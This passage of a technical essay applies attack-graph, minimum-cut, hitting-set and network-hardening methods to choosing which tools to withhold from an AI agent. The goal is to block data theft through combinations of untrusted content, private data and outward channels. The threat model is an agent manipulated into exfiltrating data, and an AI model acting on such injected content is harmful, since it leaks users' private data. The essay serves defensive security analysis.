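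Repeated labels can make an ordinary cut choose badly. For example, three separate routes might lead to a forbidden outcome, each with one step that uses the mail tool S and another that uses a minor tool found only on that route. Removing S loses 55 units of usefulness, and removing each minor tool loses 20. An ordinary cut counts the loss of S once per route, for a total of 165, so it removes the three minor tools and loses 60. Removing S would block all three routes and lose only 55.

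The difference is small here, and it is bounded in general. If no label appears on more than $f$ edges, the set of labels with the smallest total weight, $\text{OPT}$, corresponds to a set of edges with total weight at most $f \times \text{OPT}$. The minimum edge cut weighs no more than that set, and its labels weigh no more than its edges. The labels on an ordinary minimum cut therefore weigh at most $f$ times the optimum. *Solving the minimum labeling global cut problem by mathematical programming* (2019) cites this guarantee and a similar one based on the length of the longest path.

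The guarantee is of little use for a snapshot graph with thousands of edges and only a handful of labels. Zhang reports that the label problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe there is none. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within any fixed power of $\log n$ times the optimum in a graph with $n$ nodes. The algorithm Zhang proposes guarantees a cost within a constant multiple of $n^{2/3}$ times the optimum, and $n^{2/3}$ is 100 for a graph of 1,000 nodes.

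A simple graph structure doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. In *Minimum Label k-Cut on Planar Graphs*, Wang and Wang (2026) study the related task of splitting a graph into at least $k$ pieces by deleting as few labels as possible. They prove that this task remains hard as $k$ grows, even if no two cycles in the graph share an edge and no label appears more than twice.

### When a step needs two conditions at once

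A dependency graph avoids repeated labels by giving each tool one node. But a step that uses the mail tool also depends on what the attacker has already obtained. If several steps share the tool, their AND conditions cannot be reduced to single edges, so the difficulty of the snapshot graph remains in another form.

Barrère, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems*, give a small example from the attacker's side. The attacker wants to disable a device in an industrial plant, which works only if a controller $d$ works. The controller needs readings from component $b$ together with readings from either sensor $a$ or sensor $c$:

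$$d \land \big((a \land b) \lor (b \land c)\big)$$

Disabling $d$ costs 10 and disabling $b$ costs 5. The cheapest plan is to disable $a$ and $c$, which together cost less than $b$. An ordinary cut has to break every path into the controller, including the path from $b$, so it would disable $b$ as well as the two sensors, although $b$ is useless without one of them.

An agent's operator has the same problem with the roles reversed, disabling capabilities to stop an attack. If the office agent's rule for data theft were drawn with three ordinary arrows, a cut would have to remove all six tools. Barrère and colleagues point out that finding the minimum-weight set of nodes to remove from a graph with both AND and OR is NP-complete, and that flow methods may fail to capture the graph's logic.

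*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) reports that AND branches are common in real attack graphs. It models a contest between a defender and an attacker who adapts, and proves that finding the best defence becomes NP-hard once AND branches are allowed alongside OR branches. It adds that such networks are also computationally difficult to attack. That may not help an office much, since someone who wants to steal data from the agent only has to find one working combination out of eight.

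### Why the general problem is a hitting set

A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a given collection. For an agent, the collection is the list of dangerous combinations of capabilities, and a removal is safe exactly when it includes at least one capability from each combination. Jha and colleagues proved that choosing the fewest attack steps to block in an attack graph is equivalent to finding the smallest hitting set, and that the problem is NP-complete.

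Each complete path from the start of the graph to the attacker's goal uses a set of attack steps. Blocking some steps stops that path only if at least one of them is in its set. Every attack graph therefore poses a hitting-set problem, because to stop every path the defender must block at least one step from each set.

To prove hardness, Jha and colleagues use the reverse conversion, turning any hitting-set problem into an attack graph. Given $m$ sets drawn from $n$ elements, they draw $m$ separate chains from the start to the goal, one for each set. Each chain goes through the elements in order. An element's edge is labeled with that element if it belongs to the chain's set. Otherwise the edge is blank, and the attacker can always pass. The graph has only $mn + 2$ nodes, and blocking every chain requires choosing at least one element from every set. A fast algorithm for attack graphs would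 therefore also solve the hitting-set problem quickly, and that problem was already known to be NP-complete. A proposed answer to the attack-graph problem can still be checked quickly.

Their example has three elements and three sets:

$$C_1 = \{s_1, s_2\}, \qquad C_2 = \{s_2, s_3\}, \qquad C_3 = \{s_2\}$$

The chain for $C_1$ has the labels $s_1$, $s_2$ and a blank. The chain for $C_2$ has a blank, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and the chain for $C_3$ has $s_2$ between two blanks. Blocking $s_2$ alone defeats the attacker, because it appears in all three chains. Jha and colleagues observe that blocking both $s_1$ and $s_2$ works, but blocking $s_1$ is unnecessary. In the terms used for the office agent, only $C_3$ is a dangerous combination, because $C_1$ and $C_2$ contain it and so are not as small as possible.

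We can rewrite any hitting-set problem as a problem of choosing which tools to withhold from an agent. Each set becomes one rule, whose preconditions are the members of the set and whose conclusion is the forbidden outcome. A method that always finds the tools whose removal blocks that outcome with the least loss of usefulness could therefore solve every hitting-set problem.

Jha and colleagues caution that a small attack graph can represent exponentially many sets, so a practical method has to avoid listing them all.

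### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

NP-completeness rules out a fast method for every case, unless every NP-complete problem has one. It doesn't rule out a fast method that comes reasonably close. Jha and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the step that hits the most sets not yet hit. If no step belongs to more than $d$ sets, the result is at most $H_d$ times as large as the smallest hitting set, where

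$$H_d = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{d}.$$

This harmonic number grows slowly. It is about 5.2 for $d = 100$ and 14.4 for a million.

When removals are weighted, the algorithm picks the tool with the lowest weight per newly blocked combination, and the same guarantee applies to the total weight. The office agent's single-tool losses can serve as weights: 20 for W, 65 for M, 15 for F, 55 for C, 55 for S and 10 for P. Each tool belongs to four of the eight combinations.

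| Round | Tool removed | Combinations newly blocked | Price per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 4 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.50 |
| 2 | F | 2 | 15 ÷ 2 = 7.50 |
| 3 | W | 1 | 20 ÷ 1 = 20.00 |
| 4 | S | 1 | 55 ÷ 1 = 55.00 |

The total loss of usefulness is 100, but the best hitting set, S and P, loses only 65. The result is within the guarantee, which allows $H_4 \approx 2.08$ times the optimum, or about 135. The tools removed early each blocked a few combinations with little loss, but blocking the last combination, M, C and S, required a removal with a large loss, which made F and W unnecessary. An operator should therefore finish by restoring every tool whose return leaves the agent safe, which here reduces the loss to 65. This clean-up doesn't always reach the optimum. C and S are tied in the last round, and if the algorithm had picked C, the operator would have ended up removing F and C, for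 a loss of 70.

To run the algorithm on a graph without listing all the sets, the defender must count how many sets contain each step. Jha and colleagues show that the defender can do this in time proportional to the size of the graph if the graph has no cycles and no path uses the same attack step twice. One pass forwards counts the routes from the start to each node, and one pass backwards counts the routes from each node to the goal. Multiplying the forward count at the start of an edge by the backward count at its end gives the number of complete paths through that edge. Adding these numbers over all edges labelled with the same step gives that step's total.

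However, this procedure counts paths, while the guarantee applies to sets of steps. The two counts are equal only if no two paths use the same set of steps. Ten independent steps that an intruder can take in any order form 3,628,800 paths but only one set, and blocking any one of the ten steps is optimal. If each path is treated as a separate set, the guarantee is still valid but weak, because $H_d$ is then about 15.7.

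Chen and Liao (2004), in *Cost Minimization of the Attack Graph for Thwarting Network Attacks*, gave each defensive measure its own price and wrote the problem as an integer program, a set of linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each unknown is 1 if the defender adopts a measure and 0 if not. A solver finds the exact optimum in small cases. In larger ones it starts from the greedy algorithm's answer and improves it until it is stopped, so the result is never worse than the greedy answer.

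### When every danger is a pair

Suppose the office agent reads strangers' mail in every session and the company won't give that up. Untrusted content is then always present, so each danger is a pair of one data source and one outward tool. Suppose also that the host program already keeps customer records off the tracker, so C and P are harmless together. The remaining dangerous pairs are F–S, F–P and C–S.

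A graph of these pairs is bipartite, meaning that its nodes fall into two groups and every edge joins one group to the other. A minimum cut is again exact for such graphs. The operator links the source to each data tool, and each outward tool to the sink, with a capacity equal to the usefulness lost by removing that tool. Each dangerous pair becomes an edge of infinite capacity from the data tool to the outward tool. A cut of finite capacity can therefore contain only the source and sink links, each of which represents the removal of one tool, and it must remove at least one tool from every dangerous pair.

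The links from the source have capacities of 15 for F and 55 for C, and the links to the sink have capacities of 55 for S and 10 for P. The operator can send 55 units through C and S and another 10 through F and P. This fills both links into the sink, so the maximum flow is 65, and removing S and P is optimal with these capacities. The other two removals in which every removed tool is necessary, F with C and F with S, each total 70.

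The flow also gives a short proof, with no theory needed, that every safe removal reduces usefulness by at least 65. A safe removal must break both C–S and F–P. Breaking C–S reduces usefulness by at least 55, and breaking F–P reduces it by at least 10. The two pairs have no tool in common, so these losses add.

The minimum-cut method requires that the tools split into two groups, with one tool from each dangerous pair in each group. If three tools can each send out data held by the other two but not their own, the dangerous pairs form a triangle, which cannot be split this way. For an arbitrary graph of pairs, finding the removals that lose the least usefulness is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Tools that both read private data and send data out can therefore make the choice harder as well as making the agent more dangerous.

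### When every choice from three classes is dangerous

In the original office example, any choice of one tool from each class is dangerous. Although these combinations have three members, the removal that sacrifices the least usefulness is easy to find. If at least one tool remains in every class, a dangerous combination remains. To eliminate every dangerous combination, the operator must therefore remove a whole class, and removing one is enough.

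| Class removed | Tools | Summed price |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | W, M | 20 + 65 = 85 |
| Private data | F, C | 15 + 55 = 70 |
| Way out | S, P | 55 + 10 = 65 |

By these figures, removing the outward class loses the least usefulness, though the sum for private data counts task T3 twice because T3 needs both F and C. The rule doesn't depend on adding up the losses for individual tools. Removing an extra tool never restores a lost task, so however the operator measures usefulness, they only need to compare removing each of the three whole classes, even if each class has ten tools.

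A minimum cut gives the same answer if the operator draws the classes one after another. Every path from the source to the sink then passes through W or M, F or C, and S or P, in that order, so the paths are exactly the eight combinations. This works because each tool belongs to only one class.

The same reasoning applies to any graph that is a tree, in which no tool or condition feeds more than one step. Blocking an AND costs as much as blocking its cheapest precondition, and blocking an OR costs as much as blocking all of its alternatives together. For data theft this gives

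$$\min(20 + 65,\ 15 + 55,\ 55 + 10) = 65.$$

These rules give the wrong answer for the three dangerous pairs, where F and S each appear twice. They treat each pair as a separate problem and produce $15 + 10 + 55 = 80$, but the optimum is 65. AND conditions are hard because they can share tools.

Many real agents won't fit the three-class pattern exactly. The code-running tool X can access both the private files and the internet, so it is dangerous by itself and every safe removal must include it. The operator can remove X first and then apply the class rule to the other six tools. But the rule no longer applies if only some choices from the three classes are dangerous, say because the customer database never returns anything to a session that has opened a web page. In that case, a safe removal may consist of single tools from different classes.

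### A guarantee for small combinations

There is a simple guarantee for any list of dangerous combinations in which none has more than $k$ tools. Let $p_t$ be the price of tool $t$, and let $x_t$ be 1 if the operator removes it and 0 if not. Requiring whole numbers makes the problem hard, so the operator first allows fractions:

$$\min \sum_t p_t x_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t \in D} x_t \geq 1 \ \text{ for every dangerous combination } D, \qquad 0 \leq x_t \leq 1$$

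This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Its minimum loss of usefulness is no greater than the true minimum, because the best set of removals is among the solutions it allows. The operator then removes every tool for which $x_t$ is at least $1/k$.

This removal is safe because the values in each combination add up to at least 1 and there are at most $k$ of them, so at least one must be $1/k$ or more. Rounding such a value up to 1 multiplies its cost by at most $k$, so the whole removal costs at most $k$ times the optimum. For data theft through the trifecta, $k$ is 3, no matter how many tools the agent has. The greedy guarantee is better for the office agent, at 2.08, but it weakens to 5.2 with ten tools in each class, because every tool then belongs to 100 combinations.

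The triangle of pairs shows that rounding can remove more tools than necessary. If removing each of the three tools loses 10 units of usefulness, the best fractional solution sets every $x_t$ to one half, for a total loss of 15. Rounding then removes all three tools and loses 30, although removing any two would be enough and would lose only 20. For the office agent, however, the linear program sets the values for S and P to 1 and the rest to 0, so rounding changes nothing.

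An agent with 47 tools has at most 16,215 combinations of three, few enough to list. When an attack graph contains too many paths to list, the solver can begin with a few and add others as needed. Zhang describes a linear program for labelled graphs with one constraint for every path. To find a constraint that the current solution violates, the solver treats the values $x_t$ as edge lengths and finds the shortest path from start to goal. If that path is shorter than 1, the solver adds its constraint and solves the program again.

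Small combinations also make an exact search practical when few removals are needed. The search picks any dangerous combination that is still intact. At least one of its tools must be removed, so the search tries removing each in turn and repeats the process from each result. With combinations of three tools and at most five removals, there are at most $3^5 = 243$ sequences to try, compared with more than 1.5 million ways to choose five tools out of 47.

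## How do network defenders price and choose countermeasures?

Choosing a cut or hitting set requires a cost for every removal, and the costs used so far were invented. Researchers who wanted network administrators to use these methods had to work out which changes an administrator can make and what each costs.

### Removing causes instead of attack steps

Jha and colleagues looked for the fewest attack steps to block. But an administrator can't block an attack step directly and can only remove some of the conditions it depends on. *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* therefore chooses among initial conditions, which hold before the attack begins, such as an ftp service that outsiders can contact. An intermediate condition, such as an intruder's user access on a machine, results from an earlier step, so the defender can remove it only by preventing every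 step that produces it.

A patent by Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2015), *Methods and systems for determining hardening strategies*, works through a small example. An intruder on machine 0 wants root access on machine 2 and may go through machine 1. The attack steps are the same four that Sheyner and colleagues used: the sshd overflow, the trust file planted through ftp, the remote login and the local overflow. Let $f_{ij}$ mean that machine $i$ can contact the ftp service on machine $j$, and $s_{01}$ that machine 0 can contact the faulty sshd on machine 1. The intruder succeeds if

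$$f_{02} \lor \big(f_{12} \land (f_{01} \lor s_{01})\big).$$

On paper, blocking the remote logins into machine 2 would stop every route. But a login from machine 1 needs only a trust file and user access on machine 1. Both come from earlier steps, so the defender has nothing to switch off. To find the defences that can work, the method negates the formula and multiplies it out:

$$(\neg f_{02} \land \neg f_{12}) \lor (\neg f_{02} \land \neg f_{01} \land \neg s_{01})$$

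Each bracket is a complete defence. If every condition costs 1 to remove, the defender removes $f_{02}$ and $f_{12}$ for a total of 2, because the other defence costs 3.

Whoever draws the graph decides which initial conditions to list. This graph omits the remote login service and the faulty program behind the local overflow, although an administrator could often turn off the service or patch the program. For an AI agent, the tools and permissions are the initial conditions, and private data in the model's input is an intermediate condition. Negating the office agent's formula gives three defences, each of which withholds one whole class of tools.

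Multiplying out can give a much longer answer. Suppose an attacker has 20 separate routes and each needs two conditions of its own. The defender can break each route by removing either of its conditions, so there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, complete defences. Islam (2009), in *A Heuristic Approach to Network Hardening Using Attack Graphs*, identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to the exact method. The paper's heuristic ranks conditions by their price and by how many attack steps need them, then searches forwards through the graph with limited backtracking. In simulations, it found reasonably cheap defences in much less time than the exact method.

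### Pricing what an administrator actually does

The exact method also assumes that an administrator can remove each initial condition separately. *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs* (Albanese, Jajodia and Noel, 2012) calls this assumption inappropriate for real environments, where patching many systems may cost nearly the same as patching one. In the three-machine network, an administrator cannot block only machine 1 from the ftp service on machine 2. The patent therefore assigns costs to actions, each of which removes a fixed set of conditions.

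| Action | Conditions removed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Stop ftp on machine 2 | $f_{02}$, $f_{12}$ | 20 |
| Block all traffic from machine 0 | $f_{01}$, $f_{02}$, $s_{01}$ | 10 |
| Stop sshd on machine 1 | $s_{01}$ | 15 |

The defence that removes three conditions is now the cheaper, because blocking machine 0 removes all three at a cost of 10. That cost is plausible if machine 0 is a single computer, but an intruder could then switch to another. Blocking the whole outside world would presumably cost far more.

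Albanese and colleagues accept any cost function that obeys three rules. Doing nothing costs nothing, removing more conditions never costs less, and two sets of actions together never cost more than the sum of their separate costs:

$$\text{cost}(S_1 \cup S_2) \leq \text{cost}(S_1) + \text{cost}(S_2)$$

The office agent's usefulness loss satisfies all three rules, but the third can fail when tools are substitutes, as the terminal and the cloud storage were in Luo and colleagues' test. If an agent needs at least one of two tools, removing both reduces its usefulness by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

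The patent's algorithm, ForwardSearch, builds up defences from the initial conditions to the goal:

1. Sort the nodes so that each comes after everything it depends on.
2. For an initial condition, list every action that removes it.
3. For an attack step, pool the lists of its preconditions, because removing any one of them prevents the step.
4. For an intermediate condition, take one entry from the list of each step that produces it and combine them, because all those steps must fail. Do this in every possible way.
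5. At each node, keep only the $k$ cheapest entries.

For the office agent, the algorithm calculates a loss of 85 points from eliminating untrusted content, 55 from eliminating private data, and 65 from eliminating every way out. It therefore withholds F and C. This differs from the last section's choice of S and P because the algorithm counts the combined loss from removing two tools, whereas the last section scored each tool separately.

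A small $k$ saves time but can miss the best defence. In the patent's example, two attack steps lead to the goal. Action A₁ (price 10) prevents one step, A₃ (also 10) prevents the other, and A₂ (18) prevents both. With $k = 1$, the algorithm keeps only the cheapest action for each step, so it chooses A₁ and A₃ at a total price of 20. With $k = 2$, it also keeps A₂ and finds the best defence, which is A₂ alone at 18.

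This kind of mistake can build up through the graph. If at most $n$ attack steps lead to any condition, each layer can multiply the excess by up to $n$. A layer is a step and the condition it produces, so a graph of depth $d$ has $d/2$ layers, and the result with $k = 1$ costs at most $n^{d/2}$ times the optimum. With three steps per condition and a depth of six, the bound is 27 times the optimum, although Albanese and colleagues report much smaller ratios in practice. They also report that running time grows almost linearly with graph size for some settings. But the algorithm needs a tree, so it may first have to copy any part of the graph that several routes share.

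Administrators either enter the price of each countermeasure by hand or choose it from templates. Albanese and colleagues intend the price to include lost function, such as the disruption to legitimate users when ftp stops, but they offer no way to measure that loss.

### Accepting some damage

A complete defence may cost more than the organisation can spend. In *Optimal Security Hardening Using Multi-objective Optimization on Attack Tree Models of Networks*, Dewri, Poolsappasit and colleagues (2007) look for the best defences that cost less. They score the damage from each attacker gain by combining lost revenue, downtime, recovery costs, embarrassment and legal penalties, then multiplying by the expected number of attacks. A defence's residual damage is the total damage an attacker can still cause. Where the attacker has alternative routes, the calculation uses the most damaging one.

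The test network had an ftp server, a mail server, a terminal and a data server, with six ways to attack the data server. The defender could choose among 19 countermeasures, which gives 524,288 possible sets. An evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II searched these sets. It starts with 100 random sets, combines and randomly alters them to make 100 more, and keeps the best 100 of the 200. One set beats another if it is at least as good on both cost and damage and better on one of them. After 250 rounds, the unbeaten sets approximate the Pareto frontier, which consists of every set that no other possible set beats. An evolutionary search can't prove that it has found the true frontier, but five runs from different starting points gave the same result. A present-day computer could check every possible set for a network this small.

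Dewri and colleagues also combined cost and damage in a weighted sum. Equal weights gave a lopsided defence, and more balanced ones appeared only when cost had 75% to 90% of the weight. An administrator could hardly have guessed those weights in advance, whereas the frontier shows the available choices without requiring weights.

Every defence on the frontier, apart from doing nothing, allowed more damage if a single countermeasure failed. The team therefore searched again for defences whose residual damage would not rise after any one failure.

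| Countermeasures in the robust defence | Cost | Residual damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.8 |
| Two | 4 | 49.5 |
| Two others | 8 | 22.8 |
| Four | 12 | 13.5 |
| Six | 21 | 10.5 |
| A different six | 26 | 0 |

They favoured the defence that costs 12, which removes 77% of the damage for less than half the cost of removing it all. It both disables and patches the same chat program on the data server, so either measure still works if the other fails. An agent's operator could similarly remove a tool from the host program and revoke the password the tool used.

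Dewri and colleagues price each countermeasure by combining the costs of installation, operation, training, downtime and incompatibility. Only downtime and incompatibility represent lost function, and a manager has to estimate and weight them. The numbers in the experiment only kept a plausible order of importance. The total cost of a set of countermeasures is the sum of their individual costs, which they admit is "somewhat simplistic" because the costs of real measures can depend on one another.

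### An attacker who responds to the defence

A defence can look good on average but do badly once an attacker has studied it. *Optimal Security Hardening on Attack Tree Models of Networks*, a 2012 follow-up by Dewri, Ray and colleagues, gives an example showing the defender's payoffs for two defences against two attacks.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
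| Defence B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Defence B is the better choice, even though defence A has the better average. The attacker gains more from attack 1 whichever defence is in place, so the defender will get 5 with defence A and 6 with defence B. Once defence B is in place, neither side gains by changing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

In the full model, the attacker can also pay to break through a countermeasure. The attacker's payoff is the damage done minus these payments, so causing partial damage in several places may give a higher payoff than reaching the main target. The test network had the same 19 countermeasures and 13 starting points for attacks, which makes about 4.3 billion pairings of a defence with an attack. Instead of evaluating them all, Dewri and colleagues evolved 100 defences and 100 attacks side by side for 1,000 rounds. Each defence faced the best attack from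 the previous round, and each attack faced the best defence. The best strategies from the last ten rounds stayed in the populations so that each side could still counter earlier opponents. The two sides moved towards an equilibrium.

The payoffs would make poor guides for an agent's operator. The defender's score is the share of everything at stake that survives the attack, and the countermeasures count as part of what is at stake:

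$$1 - \frac{\text{damage done} + \text{price of breached countermeasures}}{\text{maximum damage} + \text{price of all countermeasures}}$$

Adding an expensive countermeasure that the attacker ignores increases the denominator and raises the score. If expense were measured as lost usefulness, the operator would raise the score by withholding a valuable tool for no reason.

The attacker's costs have a similar problem. The model assumes that expensive countermeasures are harder to breach, and sets the cost of breaching one at its price squared, divided by the highest price on the list. With the office agent's separate losses as prices, getting around the removal of the tracker tool P would cost an attacker about 1.5, and getting around the removal of the mail tool S would cost 46.5. But the host program refuses calls to both tools in the same way, regardless of how useful each tool was.

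### Minimising the attacker's best chance

Khouzani, Liu and Malacaria proposed a different measure of the remaining danger in 2019, which is the attacker's probability of success along the best available route. Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria (2022), in *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph*, describe the method and apply it to an industrial plant. Each attack step $e$ has a probability $p_e(x)$ that depends on the chosen countermeasures $x$. The defender solves

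$$\min_{x} \ \max_{\text{routes } r} \ \prod_{e \in r} p_e(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(x) \leq b.$$

In one small example, the defender can afford two of four countermeasures. The two that look strongest may cover the same routes and leave another uncovered, in which case the attacker still succeeds with probability 1. The best pair covers every route and reduces that probability to 0.2.

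A minimum with a maximum inside it is awkward to solve, but two changes turn it into a single minimisation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The solver then gives every node $v$ a number $y_v$ and requires, for each step from $u$ to $v$,

$$y_u - y_v \geq \log p_{uv}(x).$$

Adding these inequalities along any route shows that $y_{\text{start}} - y_{\text{target}}$ is at least the logarithm of that route's probability. The smallest value that satisfies this for every route is the logarithm of the most likely route's probability. The solver can minimise this difference and choose the countermeasures together, which makes the whole problem an integer program.

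Buczkowski and colleagues built this method into a tool called CySecTool and tested it on the control system of a medium-sized utility. They gave every countermeasure a direct cost, in money, and an indirect cost, which covers inconvenience and lost productivity. Replacing the controllers on the machinery has a direct cost of 100 and an indirect cost of 0, because staff wouldn't notice the change. Taking away users' permissions has a direct cost of 1 and an indirect cost of 40. Withholding a tool from an agent resembles taking away a permission, because its direct cost is almost zero and nearly all of the loss is work that no longer gets done.

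The tool computed the frontier in about ten seconds on a laptop. Buczkowski and colleagues picked several representative sets of countermeasures, which they call portfolios.

| Portfolio | Direct cost | Indirect cost | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Low | 269 | 898 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 1,124 | 1,230 | 0.025 |
| High | 1,505 | 1,868 | 0.01 |
| Everything | 2,042 | 2,028 | 0.005 |

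The "low" portfolio has 13% of the direct monetary cost of implementing every countermeasure, but 44% of the indirect cost. Staff who used to run the plant from a laptop anywhere would have to travel to the site, carry a physical key and request permissions. The budget limits only the direct cost, so it doesn't stop the optimiser from choosing countermeasures that inconvenience staff.

A defender can still compare indirect costs afterwards. A neighbouring portfolio, which lets staff log in with their own devices instead of a physical key and adds protection for the office network, reduces the indirect cost from 898 to 762 while raising the attacker's best chance of success only from 0.0506 to 0.0546. But this comparison covers only portfolios on the frontier, so it would miss one that was slightly more expensive and slightly less secure but far more convenient. For an agent, the limit has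 to apply to the indirect cost.

Most of the other numbers are judgements too. To estimate the probability of an attack step, Buczkowski and colleagues counted the uses of that technique in a public database of attacks and divided by ten. This measures how often attackers have used a technique, which may differ a lot from how often it works. They rated each countermeasure's effectiveness as low, medium, high or very high, and multiplied the attack probability by 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 respectively. They also judged the indirect costs, without measuring staff productivity. They recommend comparing the tool's choices with those of practitioners.

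### Optimising function and risk together

Callahan, Curry and colleagues (2020) object in *FASHION* that it is unclear where an administrator would get the functional cost that the 2019 method needs for each countermeasure. Their system assigns values to the work the network does and calculates what each countermeasure would interrupt. It applies to networks in which a central program controls all the routing. Its inputs are the physical network, the known vulnerabilities and a list of desired flows, each with a source, a destination, a traffic type, a size and a value. The optimiser either chooses a route for each flow or blocks the flow at a firewall.

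Several constraints keep the plan realistic. Every flow that enters a routing device must leave it or stop at a firewall there. The flows on a link can't exceed its capacity, and each routing device has a similar limit. Other constraints reproduce the AND and OR rules of the attack graph. One more constraint connects the flows to the attack graph by letting an attacker use a network connection only if the plan delivers the corresponding flow. Blocking a flow therefore loses the flow's value but also removes an edge from the attack graph.

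The optimiser minimises a weighted total:

$$\alpha \cdot O_{\text{function}} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot O_{\text{security}}$$

The function term falls as the plan delivers more value, and includes a charge for the links the plan uses. The security term adds the cost of the firewalls to two measures of risk, Reach and Path. Reach is the total impact of everything in the attacker's closure, assuming every possible exploit works. Path is based on the attacker's most likely route, as in CySecTool. A second weight, $\beta$, balances the two measures. Callahan and colleagues note that the model could instead set a minimum for function or security and optimise the other, which would match the two forms of the agent problem.

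A small example has four computers and six flows, each valued at one to three dollar signs. If only security matters, the optimiser blocks the one flow from outside, worth three signs, and the attacker cannot enter. If function matters too, it keeps that flow and blocks two internal ones, which confines the attacker to the first computer. Callahan and colleagues present this second plan as the better balance because it keeps the most valuable flow. But the two blocked flows are worth one and two signs, so if each sign is one unit, both plans lose three units and the second also leaves a computer exposed. The second plan is better only if three signs are worth much more than three times one sign.

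For the main tests, the team generated 649 cases modelled on data centres, with 4 to 432 computers and up to 2,560 flows. Between 10% and 50% of the computers had vulnerabilities. Half of the exploits needed one precondition and the rest needed two or three. Median solving times were 19 seconds for 54 computers with three flows each, 32 minutes for 128 computers with ten flows each, and 31 minutes for 432 computers with one flow each.

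The team checked the results against a fuller risk formula that combines the probabilities of all routes. The formula took up to 100 seconds to evaluate one plan, which was too slow to use inside the search. When the optimiser minimised only Path, the fuller risk fell only if the plan blocked the gateway to the internet. Using Reach and Path together gave better plans. This is a reason not to rely on the most likely route alone, although Path is less accurate here than in the 2019 method because it ignores the extra preconditions of AND steps.

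In 212 cases with 54 computers, risk varied widely with $\alpha$ while the delivered value stayed fairly stable. At $\alpha = 0.1$, risk was zero in every case. The way the team generated the cases partly explains why risk could fall so far with so little loss of value. External traffic made up 30% of the flows, so cutting off the internet would block an outside attacker and lose about 30% of the value on average. The team also drew each flow's value at random from 1, 2, 3, 5 and 25. A fifth of the flows therefore carried about 69% of the value, and the optimiser could block many of the others at little loss. In a real network, an attacker may well need the most valuable flows.

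One case shows how the best set of removals can change as security gets more weight.

| $\alpha$ (weight on function) | External flows blocked | Internal flows blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 0 |

At first the optimiser blocks more and more internal flows to stop the attacker from moving around. At 0.2 it blocks 48 external flows instead and restores every internal one, because the attacker can no longer get in. A defender who only added restrictions would have kept the 23 internal blocks for no benefit. An agent's operator could make the same mistake by withholding F and C, and then also W and M, without noticing that F and C are now safe to restore.

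FASHION's prices come closer to lost function than those of the other methods, because they follow from the work that a removal interrupts. But it values each flow separately, whereas an agent's task is worth nothing if one of its tools is missing. A small change to the program can represent this. As before, $x_t$ is 1 if the operator withholds tool $t$. Let $z_i$ be 1 if task $i$ still works. The operator solves

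$$\max \sum_i v_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \leq 1 - x_t \ \text{ for every tool } t \in N_i, \qquad \sum_{t \in D} x_t \geq 1 \ \text{ for every dangerous combination } D,$$

with every $x_t$ and $z_i$ equal to 0 or 1. For the office agent, the solution withholds F and C and keeps the web digest, the bug log and the inbox sorting, worth 45 of the original 100 points. Nobody has to guess a price for a tool, but the company still has to supply the value of each task and the tools it needs.

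## How large a graph can these methods handle?

The office agent is so small that a solver solves its program almost instantly, but real systems can have thousands of permissions. As a system grows, a computer has to build a larger graph, a solver has to search more possible removals, and the people who run the system have to accept more changes. These three burdens grow at very different rates.

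### Building the graph

The size of network these methods can handle depends more on the kind of graph than on the speed of the computer. In *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, Li and Hale (2025) built a snapshot graph for a network of 150 computers. Each node in a snapshot graph records the state of the whole network. Only a fifth of the computers had a flaw to exploit, yet the graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges, and filled 13.5 gigabytes. A dependency graph of the same network would be far smaller. Under the bound that Ou and colleagues proved for MulVAL, the rule that applies most often could apply to at most about 150² = 22,500 pairs of computers.

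Li and Hale split the work among the computers of a cluster. Each computer first expands the same few states, until there are enough unexplored ones to share out. It then explores its own share, using up to 40 parallel threads. Finally, one computer collects the partial graphs and removes the duplicates. With two computers and 40 threads on each, the job took 137 seconds, including 66 for exploration and 69 for merging.

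Doubling the number of threads roughly halved the exploration time, but adding computers made the whole job slower. Exploration took about as long with four computers as with two, probably because the computers don't share their findings and so explore many of the same states. Merging took longer because more partial graphs had to be sent to one machine. The extra computers did add memory, which is as important as speed for a large snapshot graph.

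Faster hardware can't keep up with this growth for long. One more independent attack step can double the number of snapshots, so doubling the threads allows for about one more step.

Generators that assume monotonicity avoid the problem. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) gives a running time between $n^2$ and $n^3$ for MulVAL on a network of size $n$, and $n \log n$ for NetSPA, a generator from MIT. If the network grows tenfold, MulVAL takes 100 to 1,000 times as long, and NetSPA a little more than ten times as long.

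### Solving for the best removals in Active Directory

Active Directory is the Microsoft system that most large organisations use to manage accounts and permissions on Windows networks. In its attack graph, each node is an account, a computer or a group of users. An edge from A to B means that an attacker who controls A can gain control of B. For example, an attacker with administrator rights on a computer might search its memory and take over the account of someone else who is logged in. The attacker's goal is Domain Admin, the most powerful account. Attackers and defenders both use a tool called BloodHound to find the shortest route to it.

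Each step in this graph needs only one condition, so an ordinary minimum-cut algorithm can find the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal separates the attacker from Domain Admin. The problem becomes NP-hard when the defender can't remove enough edges to block every route and has to choose which routes to leave open.

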